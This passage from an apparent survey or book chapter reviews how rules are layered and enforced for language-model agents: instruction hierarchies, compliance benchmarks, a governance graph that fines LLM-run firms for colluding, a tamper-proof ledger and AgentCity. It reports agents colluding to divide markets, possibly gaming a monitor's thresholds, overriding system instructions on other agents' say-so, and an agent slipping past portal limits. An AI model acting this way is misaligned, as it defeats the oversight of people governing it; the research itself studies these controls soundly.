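The agent in the Medicare case ran on a language model, and such agents receive most of their rules as ordinary sentences. If one worked on the shared server, it would receive the community's contract, the owner's access rules and the user's request as text. Text does not guarantee the fixed meanings or the fixed ranking that the formal systems described so far could rely on.

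In input/output logic, the same facts always trigger the same norms. A language model that reads "members must not overload the server" has to work out what counts as overloading, and it may reach a different answer if somebody rewords the rule. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) note in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that language models are sensitive to small changes in wording and lose track of their task in longer texts.

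Whether a language model will follow the ranking is just as uncertain. A logic that places Rex above his Minister has to apply that ranking, because its procedure for deriving duties uses it. For a language model, "the community's rules take priority" is one more sentence in the prompt. Training can make the model more likely to act on that sentence, but nobody can prove that it always will, so testers have to run the agent many times and count how often it complies.

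### Ranked instructions inside one model

OpenAI trains its models to rank instructions, and its Model Spec describes the ranking. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that every policy and instruction has an authority level, and that the higher level should prevail in a conflict. *OpenAI Policies & Instructions*, a guide from the University of California, San Francisco, refers to the version of 18 December 2025 and lists the levels as root, system, developer and user. Developers are companies that build products on the model, and users are the people who talk to those products. In the server scenario, OpenAI would be the community and the developer would be the owner.

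Developers and users can't override root or system rules, most of which are prohibitions. For example, the model should refuse to help a user make a bomb, no matter what the developer has written. Other policies are defaults. One discourages abusive language, but the model should generally roast a user who asks for it. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) told the model to obey developers and users except in specific categories that require a refusal or a safe alternative answer.

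Only the hard rules follow *lex superior*, the principle that a higher authority's norm prevails over a lower one's. OpenAI wrote both the rule about bombs and the default about abuse, but a user's request can override only the default, much as two firms can replace inherited contract terms. In Boella and van der Torre's terms, the ranking of norms doesn't reflect the ranking of authorities, because each rule has its own rank regardless of who wrote it.

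Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* summarises how the February 2025 version resolves conflicts between instructions at the same level. Explicit instructions override implicit ones, and then later ones override earlier ones (*lex posterior*). Text from untrusted sources has no authority by default, so instructions on a web page don't bind the agent. Mowshowitz also points out that the 2025 version moved some rules into the chain of command that had previously been outside it. Whoever controls the top level can therefore change them.

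Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has a similar structure. Anthropic sets the outer limits, businesses that build on Claude can adjust its behaviour within them, and users can make further adjustments within the limits the business allows. A business may restrict what Claude helps with, but it may not turn Claude against the users it serves. This protection resembles the server user's entitlement, but the community protects its user by threatening the owner with a sanction, while Anthropic wants the model itself to disobey the business.

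If a model ignores an instruction that the developer was not allowed to give, the instruction has no effect in that conversation, like the Minister's ban on a Saturday. But the model has to recognise the conflict in every conversation, and if it fails to, the instruction takes effect.

### How often models follow the ranking

Wallace and colleagues introduced an instruction hierarchy for language models in 2024, with a handful of levels such as system, user and tool. Agents now also receive text from other agents, databases and sensors. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) therefore tests models on conflicts between instructions across up to 12 levels. Its benchmark has 853 tasks, 427 in coding and 426 in instruction following, and covers 46 real-world agents. Language models developed the constraints, and people verified them.

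In *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026), each instruction comes with a rank or a number that shows its privilege. A simple case might contain three instructions about indentation, and the model should follow the one with the highest privilege. Unit tests and style checkers grade the code. Frontier models got only about 40% of the tasks right, although a sorting program could order the ranks without error if it were given the conflicting instructions. The results date from April 2026, and newer models may do better.

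Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, investigated why such failures occur. A system message usually comes before the user's message and has a different technical role, and it may also carry a label that names its source. If a model follows the system message over a conflicting user message, any of these differences could be the cause. The researchers built 1,080 scenarios with up to five mutually exclusive instructions and ran seven experiments that varied only how the instructions reached the model.

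In every Qwen model tested, a policy at the start of the system message lost most conflicts with later lines. In gpt-oss, OpenAI's family of open-weight models, it won most of them when the model acted. In tasks that involved tools or writing files, the policy did worse as a system message than as a labelled user message in the same position, for every combination of model and mode. This is the reverse of the hierarchy's intended order. On the server, whoever adds text late in the prompt may therefore gain influence that no authority granted.

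Training can help models follow their system instructions when other messages conflict with them. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) discusses an incident in which some agents took messages from other agents as authorization to override their system instructions. It proposes training models on artificial but very direct conflicts. In one example, the system message tells the model to put the user's message inside XML tags, and the user's message tells it to swap upper and lower case. The model should put the user's message inside the tags without changing its letters. Training on such examples improved results on four benchmarks with realistic conflicts that the model hadn't seen.

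One of the four, *IH-Benchmark* (2026), also shows how hard it is to measure compliance with rules written in prose. Fixed programs score the clear cases, and a language model, GPT 5.6 Terra, judges the rest using fixed yes-or-no criteria. The measured compliance rate therefore depends partly on how a second model interprets the rule.

These tests measure whether a model obeys the highest-ranking of several instructions it receives. A layered system also needs higher-order norms, which limit the instructions a developer may write. A model could do well on the benchmarks and still fail to notice that a developer's harmless-looking rule takes away something users are entitled to.

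### A governance graph

Another approach leaves the model unchanged and enforces the rules through separate software. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Institutional AI* because they doubt that prompts and training can bind a capable agent whose goals conflict with them. They want designers to ask which environments make compliance the agent's best choice. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) test the approach in a companion paper, *Institutional AI*, by building a "governance graph" for firms in a simulated market.

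The graph consists of states that a firm can be in and permitted moves between them:

| State | What it means for the firm | Way back to Active |
|---|---|---|
| Active | normal trading | |
| Warning | a public notice, but no charge | the warning expires |
| Fined | loses 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and at least $200 | improved conduct, or spending a credit |
| Credited | short rehabilitation after spending a credit | follows automatically |
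| Suspended | no production for a fixed time, such as five rounds | the suspension expires |

A firm earns a credit after two rounds in which the market has recovered. The states, moves and penalties are in a public file called the manifest, which nobody can change during a run. After each round, a program called the Oracle searches the market data for signs of collusion and opens a case if it finds enough. The manifest's rules then determine the move, and a second program, the Controller, carries it out if the manifest allows it. The Controller records every move, including those it blocks, in a log that only accepts additions. Firms receive a notice each round with their status and advice on how to recover.

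In the server example's terms, the Oracle reaches the verdict and the Controller imposes the sanction. Warnings and fines are forms of enforcement, and a suspension is temporary regimentation.

The manifest also contains rules about punishment, which gives the design a second level. In the experiment, the Controller turned down 244 requests to suspend a firm because the firm's suspicious conduct hadn't lasted long enough. But the Controller is a fixed program with no interests of its own, so it can't defy the manifest the way the server owner might defy the community.

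### The market experiment

In a Cournot market, firms choose how much to produce, and prices fall as total output rises. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues gave two firms, each run by a language model, the same two products to sell. The design comes from a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, and its costs and prices give the firms a reason to collude. One firm makes the first product for 40 per unit and the second for 50, and the other firm's costs are the reverse. The price of each product is 100 minus half the total quantity.

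In theory, competing firms reach an equilibrium in which neither can earn more by changing only its own output. Each firm then makes about 47 units of the product it can make more cheaply and 27 of the other, prices are about 63, and each earns about 1,444 per round. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its cheaper product and leaves the other to its rival, prices rise to 70, buyers get fewer units, and each firm earns 1,800 per round, about 356 more than under competition.

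To deter this, the researchers want sanctions that satisfy

pS ≥ Δπ

Here Δπ is the extra profit per round from collusion, p is the probability that the evidence leads to a sanction, and S is the expected loss from that sanction. With Lin's numbers, the lowest fine is 35% of 1,800, or 630. This exceeds the gain of 356 if the firm is certain to pay it, but at a 50% chance the expected fine is only 315. The next fine, 75% of the profit, would then be enough to outweigh the gain.

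The inequality covers only one round's gain, though. A firm that colludes for several rounds before anyone reacts keeps the earlier profits. In the runs with any enforcement, the first sanction took effect around the fifth round on average, and the first step on the ladder is a warning that carries no penalty.

The researchers compared three conditions. Ungoverned firms simply tried to maximise profit. In the constitution-only condition, each firm's prompt also contained a fixed text that prohibited collusion and market division, but there was no penalty for breaking it. In the institutional condition, the firms were subject to the governance graph. The models were GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both firms used the same model in three of the pairings and different models in the other three. Each of the six pairings ran 15 times per condition, for 90 runs in each. The firms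 couldn't talk to each other, but they saw the market's recent history and kept notes between rounds.

Some specialisation is normal when costs differ, so the researchers measured how far each market went beyond the competitive equilibrium. One measure is concentration, the sum of the firms' squared market shares for a product. With Lin's numbers, it is 0.537 in equilibrium and 1 if a single firm makes the whole product, an excess of 86%. The other measure is how unevenly each firm divides its output between products. Together, the two measures determine a collusion tier from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe). Concentration more than 80% above equilibrium is enough for tier 4, so complete market division counts as severe.

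| Result | Ungoverned | Constitution only | Institutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean collusion tier | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs in tier 3 or 4 | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs in tier 4 | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Mean excess concentration | 49% | 42% | 18% |
| Mean total profit | 79,829 | 76,711 | 66,815 |

The institution had a large effect by the usual convention, which is a Cohen's d of at least 0.8. Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by the typical spread of the results, was 1.28 against the ungoverned condition and 1.21 against the constitution-only one. Runs with the same models aren't fully independent, so the researchers also compared the six combinations of models. The institution lowered the mean tier in all six. If it had no effect, the chance of all six moving in the same direction would be 1 in 32.

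The written ban made little difference on average, but its effect varied by model. It lowered the mean tier from 3.20 to 2.40 for Grok-4 Fast and raised it from 2.93 to 3.60 for GPT-5 Mini. With 15 runs each, some of this difference may be chance. Still, a rule that works on one model may not work on another.

The threat of sanctions alone didn't stop the firms from breaking the rules. The institution took action in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and no run ended in tier 0. The firms mostly broke the rules, paid fines, and then moved closer to competition.

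The size of the effect warrants caution for several reasons. The Oracle monitored concentration and specialisation, and the researchers used the same two quantities to measure success. The experiment therefore shows that the firms responded to fines on these quantities, but they might have found another way to collude. The fall in profits doesn't rule this out, because the fines themselves reduced profits. The researchers also acknowledge that agents may learn to stay just under fixed thresholds. With Lin's costs, for example, a market could meet the 0.65 concentration limit for recovery and still be in tier 2.

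Firms in the institutional condition also had more information, because they received an updated notice every round while firms in the constitution-only condition read the same text throughout. A fourth condition with notices but no fines would show how much the fines mattered. The market was also much simpler than a real one, with two firms, two products, no contracts and no new competitors. The models date from 2025, and more capable ones might be better at complying or at evading the Oracle.

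A designer could replace the Oracle's statistics with a supervising language model, which could apply vaguer rules such as "treat customers fairly". In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) warn that such supervisors can share the biases of the models they watch, and that several supervisors may fail together. They recommend using different kinds of oversight signal and clearly separating the supervisors' authority. Adding another level therefore gives less protection if the same model is used at both levels.

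### Does reliability come from the model or its surroundings?

The market experiment changed the surrounding institution and kept the models the same. *Where Reliability Lives* (Marsden, Collecutt and Marsden, 2026) also tried the reverse, with different models under the same institution. In its simulated settlement, agents draw water, mine ore and haul it. A ledger checks every act an agent attempts against the actual state of the settlement, then accepts it or refuses it with a reason.

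The researchers chose five properties in advance. There should be a single accepted history, and every invalid act should be refused with a stated reason. A restarted agent should be able to recover its duties from the record. The ledger should never accept the same work twice or a false claim that a duty is complete. The researchers then disabled parts of the agents' reasoning, shut agents down mid-task, replaced all the agents with a language model (deepseek-v4-flash), and fed agents false information. All five properties held in every run.

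The agents' behaviour, however, changed a great deal. In one test, agents heard about a load of ore that didn't exist. Those that trusted the source tried to act on it about 900 times per run, and the ledger refused all 5,455 attempts. Those that distrusted the source made no attempts. In another test, two agents needed the same resource. The original agents retried about 41 times per run after a refusal, while the language model gave up after one to three attempts. The ledger kept the record correct in both tests, but the agents' own reasoning determined how much effort they wasted.

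One of the five results is weaker than it sounds, because the ledger never had to reject a false claim. The language model claimed 2,581 times that it had completed a duty, and every claim was true. Marsden and colleagues distinguish properties that were tested by real attempts to violate them from those that held without being tested.

The researchers also kept the agents the same and changed the institution, a tribunal that decides who sabotaged the supports in a mine. An improved rule for recording evidence cut false accusations from 44 to 4 in 107 verdicts. When the researchers deliberately damaged these records in another set of runs, false accusations rose from 4 to 39 in 102 verdicts, but the tribunal reached as many verdicts as before. A community that supervises its server owners by counting their verdicts therefore also needs to inspect the evidence behind them.

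The researchers built the ledger to guarantee the five properties, so the experiment tests whether the guarantees hold when agents reason poorly. Marsden and colleagues leave open whether they hold when an agent gains by getting around the ledger. The Medicare portal's limits failed in this way when an agent found a route that the operators hadn't closed. The language-model results also come from one model in one simulated world, with three runs per condition.

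### Rules across organisations

A ledger or a governance graph needs somebody who can make every agent use it. In a report for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues at the Gradient Institute classify deployments by the minimum governance that all the interacting agents share. Their three tiers are singular governance, federated governance and open environments.

| Tier | What the deploying organisation controls | What it no longer controls | Basis for trust |
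|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | every agent's goals and permissions, the infrastructure and the system as a whole | | it knows where every agent comes from |
| Federated governance | its own agents | other members' agents; the infrastructure and common rules, which it now shares | the shared framework |
| Open environments | its own agents and how it contains and checks each interaction | any framework that binds the other side | verification, or none |

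Suppose a university runs its own server and every agent on it. If something goes wrong, the university can read all the logs, withdraw any permission and test the agents together before restarting them. Once it joins the server community, it can still do this with its own agents, but it can see another member's logs only if the contract allows it or that member agrees. If it opens the server to agents from anywhere on the internet, it may not even know who operates them. It can refuse them, limit what they can reach and check what they send. For anything more, it depends on standards that others adopt voluntarily.

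Layered rules like those in the server scenario belong mainly to the federated tier, where local authorities share a common authority but keep their own machines. A single organisation can also arrange its rules in levels, but it can rewrite the rules at any level. In open environments, nobody has the role that the community has in the server scenario.

Sanctions also work differently on artificial agents. Reid and colleagues point out that dismissal and liability don't deter an agent whose identity is temporary, and that many copies of one agent can share the same flaw. If the community expels an agent, its operator may be able to return with a new copy under another name. A sanction therefore needs a target that lasts, such as the operator's membership or deposit.

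Reid and colleagues also asked companies how they use agents. In mid-2026, companies mainly used agents to help their own staff or for narrow tasks with customers, and they rarely designed several agents to work together. Researchers therefore have little practical experience with federated rules to study.

Open environments already exist, partly because consumers can deploy agents without an organisation's approval. *Governance by Design* (Ruan, 2026) examined the network around OpenClaw, a consumer agent whose users can download skills from a public registry. More than 770,000 agents had registered on Moltbook, a social network for agents, though only about 12% were active in the period studied. Ruan used the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory of social systems to list 64 functions that a working society of agents should have. Public documents showed evidence of at most 19% of these functions,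 and Ruan found no coordination between the existing institutions. The exact percentage depends on Parsons's theory and on one author's judgement about what counts, but the gaps had practical consequences, including an attack that spread 1,184 malicious skills.

### A constitution for agents that make laws

*AgentCity* is an attempt to build a common authority for agents with different owners. Ruan and Zhang (2026), in *AgentCity*, place the rules on a public blockchain as smart contracts, which are programs that run automatically and that anyone can read. The contracts form three tiers, and each tier governs the one below:

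- *Foundational contracts* state the purpose of the economy, its hard limits and who may take part. Humans write them, and agents can't change them.
- *Meta-contracts* set the procedures for making rules, carrying out work and judging disputes. In the current design, humans write these too.
- *Operational contracts* divide up particular tasks and set budgets, deadlines and quality standards. Agents make these themselves.

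In the system Ruan and Zhang describe, an agent's proposal for an operational contract needs at least five sponsors. After a debate, the agents rank all the options, and the vote counts only if at least 60% of the agents take part. A program then checks that the winning proposal stays within its budget, respects the separation of powers, and has consistent dependencies between its tasks, and that agents with the necessary abilities exist. A proposal that fails can't become a contract, so the system prevents unconstitutional legislation rather than just punishing it.

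This is regimentation applied to rule-making, like the software that would not register a server owner's ban. It works because the four tests are concrete, whereas a requirement to treat all agents fairly would first need constitutive rules, as the EU Charter did.

Every agent in AgentCity has a human owner on record, which gives sanctions a lasting target. A panel of human judges can freeze an agent or take part of its owner's deposit. The judges can't decide cases involving their own agents, and a two-thirds majority of the panel can punish one of its members. But if most agents act maliciously and the panel is corrupt too, the design offers no further defence. Ruan and Zhang estimate that under the default settings the system would take in $51,000 a month and pay out $98,700, so people would have to adjust the fees or rewards.

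Ruan and Zhang claim that holding each owner accountable will align the whole society "without top-down rules". This overstates the agents' freedom, because humans write the upper two tiers. The agents decide how they do the work, but not the terms on which others judge it.

The experiment that should test all this had no results when the paper appeared in April 2026. The researchers described it as in progress and called all their claims hypotheses. Only small pilot studies with five agents and mock contracts had taken place. The main plan has 200 agents sharing a pool of resources for 200 rounds, with 10 runs in each of four conditions:

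1. No rules.
2. Rules in prompts.
3. Rules in contracts that the agents write themselves.
4. The full system, with economic incentives and simulated human judges.

Halfway through, the researchers will add 15 hostile agents, remove 20 reliable ones and declare one completed project a failure.

Moving from prompts to contracts resembles the comparison in the market experiment, but it also gives the agents the power to legislate. In Elinor Ostrom's experiments, groups of people complied better with rules they made themselves than with identical rules imposed from outside. If compliance rises in AgentCity, the cause could be either the contracts or the agents' part in writing them. A condition in which humans write the contracts would separate the two.

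Among these designs, only AgentCity has language-model agents make rules for other agents under a higher authority's rules. The firms in the market experiment made no rules, and its Controller had no choice about following the manifest. The centres in Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' simulations had power over other agents but no authority above them. Even AgentCity's planned experiment leaves out the server owner's central decision, whether to enact a forbidden rule and accept the penalty, because the software blocks such rules before lawmakers can enact them.
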